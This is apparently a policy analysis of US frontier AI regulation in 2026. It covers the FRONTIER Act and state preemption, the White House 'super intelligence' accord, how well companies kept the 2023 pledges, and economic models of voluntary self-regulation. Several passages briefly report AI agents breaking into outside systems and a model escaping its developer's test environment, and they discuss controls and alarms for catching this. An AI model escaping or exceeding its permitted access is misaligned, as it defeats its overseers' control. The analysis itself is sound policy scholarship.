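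This voluntary arrangement looks like a substitute because it replaced a proposed binding rule, but legal limits may explain the change as well as politics does. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information about models. Forbidding their release is a much larger power, and it isn't clear which statute would let a president require a licence to release a chatbot.

### The Great American AI Act

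On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined preemption of state laws with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and violations of the safety requirements could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also included incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits twice a year, and it shielded the auditors from lawsuits.

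In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said only that the wording "could" preempt the three laws. The draft would also have overridden California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content.

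Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had complained that SB 53 was too weak to serve as a national standard, opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. That fear was reasonable, because it is hard to separate developing a model from using it. A state rule on what a chatbot may tell children, for example, might force its developer to train the model differently. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labour groups as well.

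### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among the bills introduced on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) instead says it was introduced in June, perhaps because the law firm was thinking of the earlier draft.

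The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups by size. Each group has its own duties and those of the groups above it in this table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
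| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed body to keep assessing whether its safety measures are adequate |

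The federal bill's test for a large developer is better designed than the state laws' test. A start-up that has spent several billion dollars on training but sells little would fall below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year, though its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's. The federal bill would cover it once its revenue passed $50 million over three years.

The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois law, including the rules on note-taking and the question of whether a company has "substantially complied". The licensed body that assesses very large developers would have the harder job of judging whether a company's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who only checks compliance, this body could find a framework deficient because it includes no outside testing of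 whether a model could help with biological weapons, and could recommend such testing.

The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding. The bill doesn't expressly require it to follow the advice, though later regulations might. The standard is also hard to apply, because an assessor who expected a model to speed up medical research enormously could accept a large chance of disaster. Still, the Seoul commitments and SB 53 leave such judgements to the company. The bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework.

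The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. It includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, and any theft of the model's weights. The bill does not define loss of control, but the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would have been more likely to qualify under it than under SB 53. When the bill was announced, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the sort of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

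The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, its release or the company's internal use of it. The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
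2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in effect meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

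Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. Under the Seoul deal, companies had promised to stop work on a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The bill would let the government make that decision when the danger was imminent. It would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

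### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: public information about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this ban. States would keep laws that protect children, laws on how people use AI, and general laws that don't single out AI developers. California and Illinois could probably also keep their whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas.

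The word "new" could let a state argue that the section doesn't cover laws passed before the federal act. But the sponsors evidently meant to include existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets.

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework, but section 9 has no delayed start date. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement on the day the bill became law, up to a year before the federal requirement replaced it. Until then, companies' frameworks would again be close to voluntary.

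States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

### Trahan's switch to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

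California's deadline for reporting incidents, now 15 days, shows what the switch would mean. Suppose the state shortened it to 48 hours because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in two weeks. Under the June draft, California probably could not have enforced the new deadline for three years. Under section 9(b) as introduced, it could not enforce it at all, and companies would follow the federal limit of 72 hours. With a federal floor, California could enforce the 48-hour deadline, provided the revised bill kept the 72-hour limit. All three versions would override the present 15-day deadline, but few people would object, since the federal deadline is stricter.

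The Illinois and federal audits are harder to compare than the deadlines. Illinois has its auditor check a company's public reports and its statements about risk as well as its framework, while the federal compliance audit covers only the framework. But Illinois has no equivalent of the federal licensed body that would judge whether the framework is adequate. Which audit counts as stronger may depend on whether a court compares the laws as a whole or duty by duty, and companies would have good reason to litigate the question.

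### The case for one rule and the states' reply

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), put the industry's case at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He said that states might define AI products differently and that some online safety rules already conflict. For example, one law requires a company to verify users' ages while another restricts the personal data it would need to do so. He argued that the costs fall hardest on small businesses and that some might withdraw from difficult states. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

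These arguments are stronger against state AI laws as a whole than against the three frontier laws, which overlap heavily and apply mainly to very large companies. If other states later added contradictory duties, a single federal rule would solve the problem only if it displaced stricter state laws. Trahan's floor would leave those laws in place, so it gives the industry much less than it wanted.

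Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could try different approaches for Congress to learn from. He also objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet Keith reports that he was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control of issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. That is close to the division in section 9 as introduced. On this view, his Utah bill makes sense as a stopgap until Congress acts, much as officials had described the voluntary deals in 2023.

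Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, he argued, ordinary conflict preemption could resolve any direct contradictions between federal and state law, and no broad ban on state laws would be necessary. This seems the most persuasive position for frontier safety, although states could still impose stricter rules on companies later.

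### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some may have cared only about data centres.

The new Democratic majorities make a broad ban on state laws unlikely, but they can't pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. A compromise would probably have to include some preemption of state laws, and Trahan's floor may already offer too little to win Republican support.

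Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Two of the three panelists on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler, did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. The third, Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

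Two people who shaped the earlier debates will take part in the next one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California safety bills, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks. Chuck Schumer, who hoped in 2023 to pass a comprehensive framework within months, will lead the Senate majority.

### The four questions

The Trump administration asked Congress for a national AI standard but never presented it as the successor to the 2023 deals. In its March framework, it mainly asked Congress to remove state rules. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bill that would, in substance, be a binding successor to the deals. It would be the first federal measure since Biden's order that could plausibly satisfy the pledges' expiry clause.

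As of 4 December 2026, no binding federal rule on testing, security or reporting is in force. No attempt to override the state laws has succeeded, though Utah's bill did not become law.

The FRONTIER Act is indirectly linked to the voluntary deals. Companies wrote safety frameworks and promised more in Seoul. California then made the frameworks compulsory, Illinois added an audit, and the federal bill copies much from both states. The Seoul deal may have helped start that sequence, but by 2026 the bill's sponsors had state statutes to work from and didn't need the pledges as a model.

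There is no clear case of anyone citing the voluntary commitments as a reason for Congress not to legislate. None of the six sponsors mentioned them when introducing the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of preemption argued mainly from national uniformity, growth and security, and could have made the same case without the 2023 deals. The June order on voluntary reviews looks most like a substitute for regulation, since the administration had been considering compulsory clearance a month earlier. Confirming this would require evidence that officials dropped the compulsory version because companies had offered to cooperate.

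## The September 2026 White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed new voluntary promises at the White House. Three of the companies (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The FRONTIER Act was pending in Congress, but the White House relied on companies' cooperation, as it had in June when it set up voluntary reviews of new models.

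### What the companies signed

The commitment's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. That is why some reports call it an accord and others a joint commitment. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

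The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text fills a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises to:

1. Run "robust internal controls" while it trains and deploys models. These monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
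2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find.

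Suppose a company installs an alarm that should go off when an AI agent in training contacts an outside computer. The internal team and then the auditor would check that the alarm works, and both would report to the board committee. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company had designed the alarm to go off only after an hour of contact, the auditor could truthfully report that it worked. Someone would still have to judge whether an hour was too long, which is closer to the job of the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act.

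The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might eventually give auditors firmer criteria. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord contains no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, though Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had all made that promise under the Seoul deal.

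### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed the White House commitments in 2023. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon's founder and the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, and the article doesn't explain why. Their companies had all signed in 2023.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Fifteen companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
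| Main subjects | Testing, security of model weights, public reports, information sharing, labels, research | Internal controls and who supervises them |
| Models covered | Mostly those more powerful than the frontier of the time | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Outside check | Independent experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Reports to the public | With each significant new model | None promised |
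| Expiry | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | None |
| Future law | The White House said it would pursue bipartisan legislation | It "may make sense" over time |

The accord's auditors, like those in Illinois, check the company rather than the model. They might discover that the company had switched off a safeguard, but the accord doesn't expressly require outsiders to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

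The accord is better suited to the incidents of 2026 than the 2023 commitments are, because it explicitly covers models in training and unintended access to other people's systems. But it lacks the 2023 promise of public reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to check on a company. A company could show a damning audit to its board committee and no one else.

The companies committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so their promises would continue after a law passed. This is arguably an improvement on the 2023 expiry clause, because a weak law would not release the companies from their promises. But the expiry clause at least presupposed that regulation would come. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations", and nobody undertook to propose any. Most outlets quote that wording, but *Trump says top tech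 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) has "laws and regulations".

### Self-policing as a policy

The Biden administration had called its 2023 deal a bridge to government action and said it was pursuing legislation. Trump presented the 2026 promises as the policy itself. "They're going to police themselves," he told reporters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Earlier that day he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. The vice president also praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

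Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duty. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done, whereas Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that the accord was only "a start".

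Zuckerberg also called it a start, and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. In their reported remarks, neither man named a law as the next step. Amodei said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion", which is compatible with a statute but isn't a call for one. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than companies grading only their own. His description doesn't quite fit the text, in which outside auditors do the checking, though companies might review each other's work at their regular meetings.

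Earlier that month, OpenAI had gone further and called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. Signing the accord didn't contradict this, because a company can make a voluntary promise and still want a law. But OpenAI had also said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules, while opposing California's SB 1047.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the accord a "stopgap" before federal legislation, but notes that Trump still opposes such legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Since the president didn't want a law, "stopgap" fits the hopes of some signatories better than the policy of the government that arranged the deal.

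### Could anyone enforce it?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the most developed argument for the accord. It argues that voluntary promises are flexible enough to keep up with a fast-changing technology, and that outside audits could reveal a faulty process before it causes harm. If something did go wrong, the audit records would help a court tell recklessness from an accident. Cato also argues that the FTC could act against a company that broke its public promises.

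The promises to have an auditor and a board committee are probably definite enough for that, but the promise of "robust" controls may not be. Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit.

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors but, as Duball notes, not the FTC. The FTC was nevertheless investigating several AI companies by then. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But he has also promised to enforce existing law strictly. Whether the accord has any force therefore depends partly on an agency head who is wary of new AI rules.

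Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors. Cato sees this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois will also let companies choose, but with rules on fees and publication, whereas the accord requires only that the auditor be independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method.

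Cato also objects that a new company could build a frontier model without signing the accord. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard that any careful developer should meet, but that would take lawsuits and time. Cato adds that smaller companies had no say in rules that might one day apply to them. It also fears that officials could punish companies with little justification, because the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that breaks its promises.

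Other critics thought the government would do too little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. A statute could address the concerns of both groups by giving officials the power to punish and defining the limits of that power.

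### The first two months

Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Ferguson, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and two other officials. It adopted its charter on 15 October and began 120 days of work, so its conclusions are due in February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. According to Baker Botts, the force is also considering whether existing liability laws could apply to wrongdoing by AI companies.

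On 3 December members of the force met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the following schedule from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, companies have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

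As of 4 December 2026, none of these deadlines has passed. CNA's report names no auditor and mentions no completed audit. So a company could have had no auditor two months after signing and still be on schedule. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the delay is hard to attribute to difficulty assembling safety staff. Hiring a suitable auditor may take longer.

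The schedule still improves on what the 2023 signatories had, because officials will at least have dates to ask about. As reported, it doesn't include publishing the audits.

### What the second deal reveals about the first

More than three years after the first deal, the federal government was still asking many of the same companies for promises. If Congress had passed the law the Biden administration wanted, such a deal would have added much less. The 2026 deal also weakens the idea that voluntary promises naturally lead to legislation, because a later president used the same method without intending to follow it with a law.

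The 2026 deal had more legislation to displace than the 2023 one. When the first companies signed in July 2023, Congress was not close to passing a bill that would have made the same promises compulsory. By September 2026 the FRONTIER Act was in committee, and Crowell & Moring find many of the accord's principles in it, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. Illinois had already enacted compulsory audits. A signatory could now tell legislators that it was already doing much of what they wanted to require. The accord may even have borrowed ideas from these measures, whereas a bridge to regulation would carry ideas from voluntary deals into law.

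None of this proves that the 2023 pledges kept Congress from acting. Trump opposed broad AI regulation for his own reasons and could have arranged the new accord even without Biden's. The new deal also doesn't prove that companies broke the old one. In 2023 they promised to test models for dangers such as hacking, but they didn't guarantee that no model would ever hack anything.

### The four questions

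The government has not announced a binding successor to the accord. The text leaves open the possibility of a law, but the president who signed it opposes one.

As of 4 December 2026, no federal rule requires the controls, audits or board committees that the companies promised. California already makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

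The deal is two months old, and no rule can yet be traced to it. If the FRONTIER Act or a successor passes, its audit provisions won't be evidence that the deal was a bridge to regulation, because the bill contained them two months before the companies signed.

Trump used the companies' self-policing as an alternative to regulation, which makes the September 2026 commitment the clearest federal example of a voluntary deal serving as a substitute. There is less evidence that it influenced Congress. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report had been "rendered obsolete", but according to Duball, he blamed advances in the technology and a lack of consensus rather than the accord.

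## How well the pledges were kept, and whether they weakened the demand for law

A voluntary deal can replace a law only if companies keep it. Before six companies signed the September 2026 accord, researchers had tried to score how well the signatories of the 2023 deal had kept their pledges. The scores help to show whether the pledges were an adequate substitute for regulation. They don't show whether the pledges also made regulation less likely, because even a pledge that companies ignore can persuade people that they don't need a law.

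### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators from the White House text and checked each one for 16 companies, including Apple. They considered only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. A company got one point if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 76%. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

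The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores for the eight promises varied just as widely.

| Promise | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |
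| Publish reports on new models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | The researchers gave credit for minimal steps because the promise was so vague |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team new models | 35% | Eight showed that outsiders had tested their models; two covered every listed danger |
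| Develop AI for large problems | 35% | None showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten scored zero |

The study gives two averages for the promise to secure model weights because it counts Palantir as having met none of the indicators in one place and all of them in another. Both averages are lower than the average for any other promise.

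A zero doesn't always mean that a company broke its promise. The researchers gave the same score to a company that did nothing and to one that did everything but published no evidence of it. Only the promise on public reports committed companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief. The low score for security is therefore weak evidence that security was poor. The researchers reply that at least one company disclosed something on every security indicator, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

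Under the voluntary deal, nobody outside a company could tell whether it had good security or none. A law can fill that gap. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required companies to describe their security to officials in confidence.

The promise to publish reports can be tested more fairly, because a company that publishes nothing hasn't kept it. All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may not have broken the promise. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, but the promise covered only new models more powerful than a stated frontier, so a company that never built one didn't have to publish a report.

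The scoring was generous in other places. Every company got a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, although the researchers weren't sure that members used it to share any information about risks. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Because some scores are too low and others too high, the average of 53% doesn't mean that companies kept about half their promises.

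The study also can't show whether the deal changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the researchers suspect the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. A year after the July signing, *MIT Technology Review* had asked the seven signatories for their own accounts. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied, and their answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The companies might have made the same progress without a deal.

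### Promises missed and a promise withdrawn

The Seoul deal's main promise is easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories still had not done so nine months after the summit set as the deadline. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, though the last two joined only in the month of that summit.

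Companies also miss legal deadlines, as more than 30 did with the EU's training data summaries. But the EU can impose fines, while the governments that arranged the Seoul deal had no such power over the eight.

A company can also withdraw a promise it has kept. Anthropic had pledged in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

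It is debatable whether the new policy breaks Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky. Both the Seoul text and California's SB 53 let a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. If a law had required every developer to pause in the same circumstances, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear that a competitor would overtake it during a pause.

### How a pledge can head off a law

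*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) uses a game to model why companies might cut pollution when no law requires it. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether organising a campaign for stricter rules is worth the trouble. If they campaign, both sides lobby the government. Firms then produce under whatever rules result. Because firms can anticipate what consumers will do, they may cut just enough pollution to deter a campaign.

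A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a law on testing would be worth 100 to the people campaigning for it, and the companies' pledge already gives them a benefit of *v*. A successful campaign would then gain them only 100 − *v*. If their chance of success is *p* and the campaign costs *K*, they go ahead when

*p*(100 − *v*) > *K*

Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners, their chance of winning it (*p*) is 0.3, and campaigning costs them 18 (*K*). Without a pledge, they expect to gain 30, so they campaign. A pledge worth 40 reduces the expected gain to 0.3 × 60, or 18, which no longer exceeds the cost, so they stop and the companies avoid the law. If an accident then makes politicians more willing to act and *p* rises to 0.5, the expected gain is 30 even with the pledge, and the campaign resumes. To stop it, the companies would have to offer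 a pledge worth 64.

In this example, the pledge leaves the campaigners better off, with a certain 40 instead of an expected net gain of 12. Maxwell and colleagues reach a similar result in their full model, where under certain conditions both firms and consumers do better when a voluntary measure prevents a law, because they avoid the cost of a political fight. But this compares the pledge with a campaign that would probably have failed, and the pledge still leaves the campaigners 60 worse off than the law itself would have.

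The model also helps to explain why a government might have to organise the pledge. Each company would prefer its rivals to make the concessions needed to head off a law, so companies acting separately will sometimes promise too little to stop it. Companies that coordinate can prevent a law in more situations. The White House largely solved this coordination problem for the leading developers when it gathered them and gave them the same list of promises.

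However, the model assumes that firms can't undo their voluntary measures, for example because they have built cleaner machinery into their factories. A note in the paper says that a non-binding measure has no strategic effect. The AI pledges don't meet this condition. If campaigners see only an even chance that companies will keep a pledge worth 40, they should value it at 20. The expected gain from a law is then 24, so they should keep campaigning. By this reasoning, the 2023 pledges could have discouraged campaigners only if campaigners overestimated the pledges, or if companies had made them hard to abandon.

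The paper's evidence comes from American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992 although no regulation required it. The researchers used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation in each state, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects who joins. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods their factories shipped. This supports the idea that firms act voluntarily when they expect a law, but it doesn't show that their action then prevented one.

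### Pledges when no law is likely

If *p* is below 0.18 in the example, a campaign isn't worth its cost even without a pledge. Nonnecke doubted in 2023 that Congress could pass an AI law, which implies that *p* was very low. If that was right, the companies had no federal law to prevent and must have had other reasons to sign.

The companies may have been responding to a threat other than regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a situation with no active regulator, in which firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, leaving activists better off and firms worse off. AI companies had customers and employees who worried about safety, and refusing an invitation from the president would have looked bad.

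The government's reasons may matter more, since it arranged the deal. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in *Regulation* by Lyon, one of the economists behind the pollution model, distinguishes programmes that an industry sets up itself from those that a government sponsors. Industries tend to act when they face a strong threat of regulation, while American governments tend to set up voluntary programmes when they can't get a law passed. In early 1993, for example, the Clinton administration considered several energy taxes, including one on carbon. Opposition forced it to drop the idea by June, and later that year it presented a climate plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

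That account fits the White House deal of 2023 quite well, and it suggests that the deal was a response to a weak Congress rather than a cause of its inaction. But Lyon warns that companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect the government to offer a voluntary programme once it fails. A deal can therefore weaken later bills, even if nobody mentions it, because companies have learned to expect this. AI companies would have learned it from the accord of 2026.

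### Why companies may come to want a law

A pledge can also make companies more willing to accept regulation. Suppose a testing law would cost every developer 10 a year, and one company already spends 8 on tests it promised to run. The law would cost that company only 2 more. If a rival that runs no tests has to pay the full 10, and the first company gains business worth 5 as a result, the first company comes out 3 ahead. Maxwell and colleagues exclude this possibility from their model by assuming all firms are alike and no new ones can enter the market. AI developers are not all alike, judging by their scores, which range from 13% to 83%.

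Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to halve production by 1999. The following year DuPont volunteered to stop producing CFCs altogether by 1999, and in 1990 governments amended the treaty to require everyone to stop by 2000. Many people credited DuPont's decision with encouraging the stricter rule. The company had shown regulators that ending production was affordable, and it stood to gain because it was well ahead of its competitors in developing alternatives.

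Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that does a lot voluntarily reveals that its compliance costs are low. If a law passes, officials may then enforce it more strictly against that firm than against others. A company that could comply cheaply may therefore prefer to do as little as its rivals. This would give AI companies a reason to keep quiet about their safety work, in addition to the security concerns that may have lowered their scores.

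Companies' positions on California's SB 1047 only partly support the idea that those with the best compliance records want laws. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the compliance study, but OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic cautiously favoured it.

There is better evidence that a company's example can persuade legislators. Anthropic told California's Assembly that following its own framework was a reasonable burden, much as DuPont had shown that it could do without CFCs. The findings in SB 53 later cited such frameworks as established practice.

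### Do pledges make people want less regulation?

In the numerical example, campaigners weigh costs and benefits, but a pledge may affect opinion more directly. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict pollution rules among voters and officials, and among environmental activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists decide whether to start a campaign and officials influence whether it succeeds. Activists might also have been expected to recognise a weak programme. A pledge that reassures officials lowers the campaign's chance of success, *p*, as well as raising *v*. In the earlier example, a pledge worth 20 doesn't stop the campaign when *p* is 0.3, because the expected gain of 24 still exceeds the cost of 18. If the pledge also convinces officials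 that the problem is under control, and *p* falls to 0.2, the expected gain drops to 16 and the campaign ends. A fairly weak pledge can therefore reduce a bill's chances more than its contents would suggest.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that announcements of changes companies had made to their practices could increase support for a law, although the effect depended on people's political views. This may be because an announcement draws attention to a problem and makes it seem serious enough to regulate. The article notes that scholars had long debated whether voluntary action crowds out regulation but had generally not asked whether it changes what voters want.

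It isn't obvious whether voluntary pledges on AI would reduce public support for a law or increase it. Most people already knew about pollution, so what they learned from a voluntary programme was mainly that companies were dealing with it. But many Americans may have learned from the White House announcement in July 2023 that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. That could have increased their support for a law even as the companies' promises reassured them.

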